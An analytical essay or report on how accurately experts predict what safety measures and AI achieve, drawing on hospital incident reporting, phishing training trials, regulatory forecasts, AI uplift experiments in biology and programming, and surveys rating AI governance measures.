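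Hospitals adopted incident reporting after an American report, *To Err Is Human*, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. But in 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm suffered in hospital by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often didn't realise that they should report what had happened.

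Because so many harmful events go unreported, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events a year and staff report 14% of them, or 140. If a new system doubles the reporting rate to 28% while better care cuts harmful events to 800, the hospital receives 224 reports, 60% more than before, even though patients are safer.

Some of the difference between the two fields probably comes from the setting. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft along the same routes, so one report can protect thousands of flights. A crew also usually knows when it has nearly hit a mountain, whereas a nurse may not know whether a patient got worse because of an error or an illness. An expert who expects AI incident reporting to work because it worked in aviation assumes that developers and users will recognise incidents, feel safe reporting them and have systems similar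 enough to learn from each other's reports.

### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations do this monthly.

Early studies seemed to support phishing training. People who received it did better on quizzes and in laboratory exercises, and in some organisations fewer staff clicked on simulated phishing emails as the simulations continued. Later results conflict. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes some studies in which clicks fell after training and others in which they stayed the same or rose. In some of the studies that reported improvements, most participants hadn't read the lesson.

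*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled tests of phishing training, with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, then sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Across the ten emails used, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average click rate was about 14%.

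Ho and colleagues also found why the training achieved so little. Only employees who clicked saw a lesson, and in a typical month only about 10% did. People spent less than ten seconds on more than half of the lessons they opened. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A separate annual security course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

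The test also shows how an organisation could mistake useless training for a success. About 31% of employees clicked on an email about holiday policy, but only 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. If an organisation sent the first email before training and the second after it, clicks would fall by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues avoided this error because their control group received the same emails.

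Even a real reduction in clicks may not reduce break-ins by much. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees and needs only one to click. If each has a 14% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time. If training lowers the chance to 12%, the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time.

### Forecasts of what regulations achieve

Environmental and workplace safety rules are the closest of these cases to AI regulation, and the agencies that write them often publish numerical forecasts. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such forecasts with later results for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

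Regulators also overestimated benefits, though less often. In a 1999 version of the study that covered 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues also examined how much each rule reduced pollution or another hazard. They counted a forecast as accurate if the result was within its stated margin of error or, for a single figure, within about 25% of it. Regulators forecast the reduction accurately for ten rules, overestimated it for nine and underestimated it for four. There wasn't enough evidence to judge the other two.

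The regulators predicted much more accurately than the behavioural scientists, whose average forecasts in three sets of trials were between two and 15 times too high. But the regulators had advantages. Many rules specified how much each factory could emit, engineers had measured what the equipment could do, and agencies could inspect the result. Most of the outcomes also come early in the outcome chain. A regulator can correctly predict how much sulphur a power plant will stop emitting but still misjudge how many lives that will save.

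Two common errors were wrong assumptions about what would happen without the rule and about how many firms would comply. Harrington and colleagues illustrate them with a rule requiring 100 plants to cut their pollution from 100 units each to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The expected reduction is 7,500 units. If the plants were emitting only 50 units each before the rule, the reduction is 2,500 units at the same total cost, so the cost per unit triples. If the plants start at 100 units but poor enforcement leaves each emitting 50, the reduction is 5,000 units.

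The two errors can affect a decision differently. If half the firms ignore a rule and spend nothing on it, its costs and benefits both fall by about half, so it may still be worth the cost. If pollution was already low, firms may pay the full cost for a third of the benefit. The second error could apply to an AI audit law if developers would have found most of the faults themselves.

Regulators also have trouble predicting how firms will comply. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the agency had expected. Unexpected methods can make a rule cheaper. For example, power companies found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had thought,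 which helped reduce the cost of controlling acid rain. But firms looking for the cheapest way to comply may also find one that satisfies a rule's wording without achieving its purpose.

Older reviews found that rules usually cost less than forecast, but Fraas and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive because the reviews covered small, overlapping sets of rules. Researchers tend to study rules that have data available, especially rules for power plants. Regulators may forecast less accurately for rules whose results are harder to measure, but nobody can check this without the missing data.

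### What separated the measures that worked

Fast feedback helps only if it concerns the harm itself. A cardiologist could see extra beats disappear from a heart monitor within days, which must have made the drugs look effective. The deaths were much harder to notice, because at the trial's rates a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. No doctor could confidently attribute one extra death to a prescription. Doctors had the same difficulty noticing the benefits of treatments that worked. Experience can therefore make experts more confident without making them more accurate.

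Even a study that measures harm directly may not predict how well a safety measure will work. The checklist pilot counted deaths, but it had no comparison group and took place in hospitals with unusual support. Its result poorly predicted what happened when all of Ontario adopted the checklist. Researchers could compare the forecasts for the sulphur rules with detailed data reported by power plants, whereas Ontario's ministry relied on hospitals to say whether they had used the checklist.

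These cases can't show how much each factor matters, because there are only a few of them, researchers studied them partly because the results were surprising, and the factors often occur together. Poor execution can't explain the results of the heartbeat drugs, which suppressed the extra beats as doctors intended. It is a much more plausible explanation for the checklist and phishing training, where an organisation could record the measure as done even if staff barely paid attention.

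Many AI governance measures carry the same risk. A regulator can easily confirm that a company published a risk assessment or hired an auditor, but it takes more work to find out whether the assessment changed a decision or the auditor saw the most capable model. If the regulator checks only the paperwork, nearly every company could comply while the measure does very little, and experts who rated it highly might take the high compliance as proof that they were right.

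## Expert forecasts about AI compared with results

AI specialists might predict better than the cardiologists and behavioural scientists did, or they might predict worse because their subject changes so quickly. Since 2022, researchers have collected numerical forecasts about AI and compared some of them with results. These forecasts are mostly about what AI systems can do and how much they help their users, not the effects of governance measures. But an expert who misjudges how dangerous AI is, or how soon it will become dangerous, will probably also misjudge how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

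### Novices in a biology laboratory

One argument for restricting AI models is that they might help untrained people make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested part of this claim. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to attempt tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

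Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
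| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters. But the gap between the virologists' two medians was only slightly larger than the superforecasters' gap. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how easy novices would find the work, with or without AI.

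The differences between groups could be due to chance. The virologists' forecast for people using models was higher than everyone else's, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. The gaps between superforecasters and the other experts were even less certain. Parry and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about whether forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of biology.

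The trial also measured the models' effect imprecisely, because only nine people completed all three tasks. By a standard formula, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven. The panel's forecast of a 15-point rise was therefore clearly too high, while the superforecasters' forecast of eight was only just outside the range. The panel did better in relative terms, because it expected the models to make success 2.25 times as likely and Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out a figure as high as 2.6.

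The trial found signs of a modest benefit from using AI models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be below 1. The trial is therefore better evidence that experts overestimated novices than that they were wrong to expect AI to help somewhat.

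The trial's designers were also too optimistic. They recruited about 75 people per group because they expected far more successes than occurred. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Anyone planning a trial of a governance measure would have to make a similar guess about how often the harm occurs, and a bad guess could make the result inconclusive.

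### How little the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A large outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median was 0.2%. Thirty of them left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it.

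A small change is defensible because the trial tested mid-2025 models, and the forecasters expected later ones to help more. They predicted that 11% of the model group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2030. An attacker also needs more than laboratory skill, and accidental leaks from professional laboratories don't depend on novices.

Still, the forecasters' answers to another question suggest that the trial's result should have lowered their risk estimates somewhat more than it did. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the model group succeeded and 0.3% if 5% did. In the actual trial, they had expected a success rate of 27% and learned that it was about 5%. Based on their 2026 answers, that difference would have cut their risk estimate by more than half, but they cut it by a third.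 The comparison is rough because it uses medians from separate questions, and the 2026 question concerns newer models. But if forecasters change their risk estimates this little after a trial, experts may also change their ratings of safeguards little after a surprising test result.

### Programmers with AI tools

Experts also overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task.

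Economists forecast that the AI tools would reduce the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts forecast 38%. Both groups had detailed information about the study, and the researchers offered up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The tools increased the time by 19%. That estimate was uncertain, but even the lower end of its range was a 2% increase.

The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed that it had saved them 20%. They used the tools daily but did not learn the effect, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. A company's safety staff could misjudge the effect of an audit or a risk assessment for the same reason.

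The slowdown does not apply to current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025. Its raw estimates are that ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Using a model, METR estimated in July 2026 that an eightfold rise in code output would make researchers about three times as productive overall.

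The experts who forecast a large speed-up were wrong about the AI tools of early 2025, but their forecast might have been much closer for tools released a year or two later. It is therefore hard to judge a claim about the effect of AI, or of a safeguard, without a date, and the statements in the 2023 survey had none.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts asked to forecast what AI systems will be able to do have usually underestimated them. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the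 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On those four questions, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the specialists did better on AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their general forecasting skill. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

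Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

A newer panel has also underestimated AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who make regular forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model reached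 the 2030 forecast by solving five.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had occurred within three weeks.

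The panel's most striking error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof with several proof-checking programs.

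Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the rules of the prize more than doubts about AI. Several respondents pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and an award, so they thought a 2027 award was almost impossible. The prize's organisers still haven't decided whether to give it for the Riemann proof, as The Week reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* So two experts with the same view of AI could have given very different probabilities because they read the question differently.

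When an event that experts gave a 10% chance happens, that doesn't show they were badly calibrated, since a tenth of such events should happen. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as the number of questions suggests. If AI progresses faster than an expert expected, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and long tasks would all be too low, so these errors may come from a single mistake.

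### Benchmarks and wider effects

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. Most respondents said they had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected AI to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly accurate, but their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate.

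| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
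| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column shows how well calibrated the forecasters were. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, so about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. Across the survey's five benchmarks, an average of 81% did. For revenue, only 58% did, so many people were too sure of forecasts that were far too low.

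Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on wider effects than on benchmarks, where they could extend a record of past scores. That is a reason to expect even larger errors in forecasts about governance measures, because almost nobody has recorded how those measures affect harm. The survey forecasts were also easier to make than a forecast of a law's effect over a decade, because they covered only a year and many respondents had seen a recent jump in scores before they answered.

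The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. These errors went in opposite directions, but they concern different outcomes, a company's rating of a model and the success of novices in a laboratory. A company may raise its rating because a newer model answers questions well, even if novices still fail at the laboratory work. So if an expert's forecast of one outcome was too low, we can't tell from that whether to adjust their forecast of the other up or down.

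### A forecast of what safeguards would achieve

Experts came closer to forecasting the effect of governance measures in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

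The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The researchers then asked experts to keep the influenza assumption and add two safeguards. Companies would have to keep model weights private and protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

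The experts thus expected the safeguards to remove about two-thirds of the total risk and nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. A regulator can compare these estimates with the cost of the measures, which isn't possible with agreement ratings. But like Uuk and colleagues' ratings, the estimates leave out the chance that governments won't act.

Most participants in the study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts were a simple rule for updating, the estimate of epidemic risk should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But the institute later surveyed the panel that forecast the Active Site trial, and its median estimate was 0.3% for a slightly broader kind of outbreak.

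The two panels contained different people, some of whom may not have known about the test result, so this comparison can't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. Experts who imagine AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also assume that AI has become much more capable in every other way. Their 1.5% estimate would then depend on that broader progress, and one test result wouldn't be enough to justify it.

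### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

A forecast of what a safeguard will achieve includes predictions of the risk with it and without it. Only one of these conditions can occur, as with the two scenarios in the study by Saeri and colleagues, so no one can ever score the other prediction.

The prediction that does apply may take centuries to check when the harm is rare. Suppose governments adopt the safeguards, and one expert thinks the annual risk is now 0.4%, while another thinks the safeguards are useless and the risk is still 1.25%. Every year without an epidemic slightly favours the first expert. The number of such years, *n*, needed before the evidence favours that expert by 20 to 1 is

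$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.996/0.9875)}\approx 350$$

An epidemic would favour the second expert by about three to one, but a single event would still leave much doubt. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue more generally in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

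Even frequent outcomes wouldn't solve the problem, because governments may adopt safeguards when they are most worried. Suppose the annual risk is 4% in dangerous times and 0.5% in calm ones, and a screening law halves it in both. If governments pass the law only in dangerous times, the risk is 2% with the law and 0.5% without it. A forecaster who gives these figures will receive an excellent score, but a regulator who takes the difference as the law's effect will conclude that the law quadruples the risk.

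The 2025 study reduced this danger by telling experts to assume the same level of AI capability with and without the safeguards. That is the right comparison for a regulator, but it makes the answers harder to score because governments won't hold everything else constant. Random assignment solves both problems. The Active Site trial randomly assigned people to work with or without models during the same period, so the researchers could check the forecast for each group and the predicted difference between them.

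A similar trial could test a safeguard directly by giving one group models with their safety filters on and another group the same models with the filters off. Experts could forecast how much the filters would lower the success rate. The researchers would need an easier task than the full sequence, since a success rate of 5% could fall by only five percentage points. They could use the task of growing cells, at which more than two-thirds of the model group succeeded, but the filters may not block help with such an ordinary technique.

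Vague questions can also be scored against the judgment of later experts. Murphy and colleagues will survey their panel in December 2030 to settle whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. However, this kind of score measures how well experts predict other experts' judgments. If a future panel still overestimates how well audits work, a forecaster who expects that mistake will score better than one who is right about audits.

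In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, where forecasts can't be scored. The most accurate forecasters did not clearly agree with each other about those risks more than the rest did, so a regulator who followed them would not have got a distinctive answer.

### What the errors mean for ratings

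Experts who misjudge the speed of AI progress can rank measures wrongly even if they understand the measures perfectly. Suppose a licensing system would remove 50% of a risk but takes four years to set up, while a reporting duty would remove 20% and takes one. If the danger is five years away, licensing is better because both measures will be ready in time. If the danger begins today, licensing protects people for only one of the next five years and removes 10% of the total risk in that period, while the reporting duty protects them for four years and removes 16%. Experts who expected virologist-level AI after 2030, when it was months away, could easily have favoured the slower measure.

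If experts think biological attacks are half as likely as they really are, they will undervalue every safeguard against them by the same proportion. The order of those safeguards won't change, but all of them could wrongly rank below a measure against discrimination. This matters if a regulator uses a survey that covers several kinds of risk, such as the one by Uuk and colleagues, to divide a budget between those risks.

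The AI forecasts provide almost no evidence about how well experts rank measures, because Active Site and METR each tested one main intervention. Panels in the social science trials often ranked policies well despite overstating their effects, so the errors in the AI forecasts are no reason to assume that a panel has ranked safeguards wrongly.

There is also little reason to think that quick ratings avoid these errors. Experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and often explained their reasoning, but they still underestimated AI. The much quicker answers to the 2023 survey may rest on equally mistaken beliefs about what AI can do and when. The survey didn't record those beliefs, so nobody can adjust the ratings to account for them.

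## Whether agreement follows effectiveness or familiarity

A familiarity effect occurs when experts rate a measure higher because it is well known or already in use, not because it works better. This effect is hard to rule out in the AI surveys because highly rated measures, such as risk assessments, audits and incident reporting, are also standard practice in older industries. Experts might have rated these measures highly because they judged them accurately or because they favoured what they had heard most about.

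### How familiarity could raise ratings

Researchers can only ask about measures they have come across, so familiarity affects which measures a survey includes. Uuk and colleagues built their list from a literature review guided by their own judgement. Their criteria included whether experts had recommended a measure for similar risks, whether it fitted standard risk management, whether some companies already used it, and whether it had worked in related fields. The first three criteria favour established measures whether or not they work. A new measure could have a plausible mechanism and still do badly on all four.

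Databases of AI measures have the same limitation. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, sorted 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises this taxonomy for relying only on published literature. Its researchers had to add new categories to cover how people had responded to real AI incidents, so the frameworks had left out some measures that people use when a system fails. When Schuett and colleagues invited the experts they surveyed to name missing practices, the experts suggested dozens, including caps on the size of models and simulated cyberattacks on a lab's own systems. Nobody rated these suggestions, so the survey's rankings compare only the 50 practices on its list.

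Once a measure is on the list, repetition may raise its ratings. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which college students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition can also raise ratings of how likeable or important something is, so it could also affect a survey that asks what companies should do.

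Half a point on a seven-point scale equals a third of a point on a five-point one, which would have lifted the practice ranked 25th in the 2023 survey to about ninth. But experts thinking about their own field may be harder to sway than students judging trivia. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), which summarises the research on people before testing AI models, reports that the effect grows with more repetitions, shrinks as time passes, and disappears if people judge a statement's truth when they first see it. This last finding would protect experts who read proposals critically, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1977 experiment, in which students rated the statements at every session and the effect still appeared. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), the effect also disappears when people know whether the statement is true.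 Experts on AI audits don't have that protection, because nobody has measured how much harm audits prevent.

People also tend to overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of names, such as one with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. An expert asked whether incident reporting works might similarly think of its success in aviation and not of the hospitals where staff reported little.

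A good impression of one quality can improve people's judgments of other qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a filmed interview in which a teacher with a foreign accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version were much more likely to find the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, though these were the same in both. An expert who regards audits as respectable and fair might also rate them as effective without thinking separately about what auditors would find.

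Experts in Delphi studies may also move towards the group's answers, because they are shown them. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions repeatedly and showed some of them the others' estimates. The estimates of the students who saw them grew more alike, but the group's average didn't become more accurate. If most of a panel starts out favouring well-known measures, later rounds could make that preference look like a consensus. This can't have affected the surveys by Schuett and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues, which had only one round. The RAND study had three, and its panel became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures, so convergence doesn't always raise the ratings of the listed measures.

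These experiments make a familiarity effect plausible, but most tested students on questions that had little to do with their expertise. We have to judge from the surveys themselves whether familiarity also affects how AI specialists rate governance measures.

### What the "I don't know" answers suggest

Neither of the two surveys asked experts how well they knew each measure, but both let them answer "I don't know", which is a rough substitute.

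In the results published by Schuett and colleagues, practices that drew more "I don't know" answers had lower average ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 50 practices. The averages exclude those answers, so the lower ratings came from people who did have an opinion.

The four practices with the most "I don't know" answers were all in the bottom seven:

- enterprise risk management, or managing all of an organisation's risks together (25.5%)
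- notifying affected parties (22.2%)
- scrutiny of one lab by another (17.9%)
- notifying other labs before deployment (15.8%)

Without these four, the correlation is still about −0.5. A familiarity effect would produce such a correlation, but people also say "I don't know" about ideas they understand. For example, an expert may understand what it means for a lab to warn its rivals before a release, but not know whether the warning would make the release safer or speed up a race. An expert who is torn might choose "I don't know" while a colleague with similar doubts chooses a low rating.

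Respondents' lack of knowledge is clearer in the case of enterprise risk management. Schuett and colleagues remark that many didn't know what it was. It had support from 57% of all respondents but 76% of those who gave an opinion, so a reader who saw only the first figure would underestimate its support among informed respondents.

The origins of the practices also hint that agreement follows familiarity. Schuett and colleagues give two examples of practices that labs already followed, risk assessments before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities, which ranked first and second. Third-party model audits, their example of a practice that a lab was planning, ranked third. Incident reporting and governance audits, their examples of proposals from the literature, ranked tenth and 31st. But five examples can't establish a pattern, and the labs may have started with the practices that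 their staff, who made up half of the sample, thought most important.

The survey by Uuk and colleagues has a more mechanical problem. The researchers told experts to choose "I don't know" if they were unfamiliar with a measure, but the published percentages include everyone, so each of these answers lowers a measure's agreement as much as a disagreement would. This lowered agreement on advanced information security, which protects models from theft, more than on most measures. Depending on the risk, between 21% and 25% of experts said they didn't know how effective it would be, compared with between 5% and 9% for whistleblower protections.

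| Risk | Information security: all experts | Information security: experts with a view | Whistleblower protections: all experts | Whistleblower protections: experts with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 63% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Democratic processes | 49% | 65% | 66% | 72% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 66% | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| Discrimination | 36% | 47% | 70% | 76% |

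Among experts who gave a view on biological weapons, support was slightly higher for information security than for whistleblower protections, but the difference is too small to prefer either measure. The published percentages put whistleblower protections nine points ahead only because they include people who said they didn't know.

Some unfamiliar measures still get low agreement when the "I don't know" answers are left out. A quarter or more of the experts didn't know how well unlearning would work. Among the rest, only 21% thought it would protect democratic processes, though 67% thought it would help against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They seem to have been judging the technique and not simply reacting to an unfamiliar name, because removing dangerous knowledge from a model is obviously relevant to weapons but has very little to do with elections.

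### Counting how often people mention a measure

Another rough test is whether experts gave higher ratings to measures that the literature mentions more often. Uuk and colleagues list the sources they drew on for each of their 27 measures, and the MIT taxonomy records how many of its 13 frameworks contain each type of measure. The table compares these counts with the share of experts who agreed that a measure would be effective, averaged over the four risks.

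| Measure | Sources cited by Uuk and colleagues | Frameworks containing this type of measure | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 7 | 11 of 13 | 81% |
| Information security | 6 | 11 of 13 | 53% |
| Whistleblower protections | 2 | 7 of 13 | 71% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 1 | 12 of 13 | 75% |

Incident reporting fits the idea that ratings follow familiarity. The other three don't fit it well, at least when familiarity is measured by the number of sources. Whistleblower protections and external assessment of testing have three sources between them, yet both are among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. Information security has six sources but much lower agreement. Labels that identify AI-generated content, another exception, had four sources but were among the five lowest-rated of 37 measures in a pilot survey and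 did not make the final list.

These exceptions are weak evidence against a familiarity effect, though, because the number of works the researchers cited for a measure is a poor proxy for how often the respondents had come across it. The literature often recommends information security, for example, yet more than a fifth of the experts had no view on it. Few of the AI sources mention whistleblower protections, but anyone who has worked in a bank or a hospital has probably heard of them. Similarly, an expert who has never read about external assessment of testing will recognise it as a kind of audit.

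The MIT counts fit the familiarity explanation slightly better. All 13 frameworks include some form of risk management, and 12 include testing or auditing. In Uuk and colleagues' panel, agreement averaged 79% for risk assessments before deployment and 77% for third-party audits. Only five frameworks include methods of aligning models with human values, and five include staged release. The nearest equivalents in the survey, harmlessness training and staged deployment, averaged 43% and 58%.

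But these categories are broad, and deciding which survey item belongs in which category takes some guesswork. The comparison is also partly circular, because the surveys by Schuett and colleagues and by Uuk and colleagues are two of the 13 documents. Counting the 831 individual measures instead of the documents would be worse, because two long government publications, one American and one British, supply 45% of them. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often frameworks mention a measure may not reflect its importance or how many companies have adopted it.

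Experts' doubts about feasibility don't clearly show whether agreement follows effectiveness or familiarity either. The measures that Uuk and colleagues' panel most often called infeasible were unlearning, know-your-customer checks (verifying who is buying access to a model) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release). Unlearning had the lowest average agreement of the 27 measures, at 32%. Know-your-customer checks came 19th, at 56%, but safety cases came 13th, at 61%. Experts chose "not feasible" instead of rating effectiveness, so each such answer necessarily lowered agreement. The effect was small, because at least 91% of experts considered each measure feasible. Know-your-customer checks are routine in banking, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely reason for doubting them.

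Several of the measures the panel rated highest overlap with commitments that AI companies had already made. Experts may favour what companies do, companies may adopt what experts favour, or both may have good reasons to prefer the same measures. Ratings collected at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

### Experts who know the subject and don't change their minds

One sign that familiarity distorts judgement would be that people who know a field well respond less to disappointing results. Political scientists tested this with 280 academics and research staff, who forecast the outcome of a trial in Pakistan. In the trial, constituents received automated phone calls with messages recorded by members of a provincial assembly. Some calls included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The trial tested whether the calls improved people's opinions of their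 representative and the government, and made them more likely to hold politicians to account.

The calls had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, either in a pilot or in the full trial. The forecasters often expected effects more than five times as large as the estimates from the full trial. They also predicted that just over half of the households would answer the phone, which was about 25 percentage points too low, and that just over half of those would answer the question, which was about 25 points too high.

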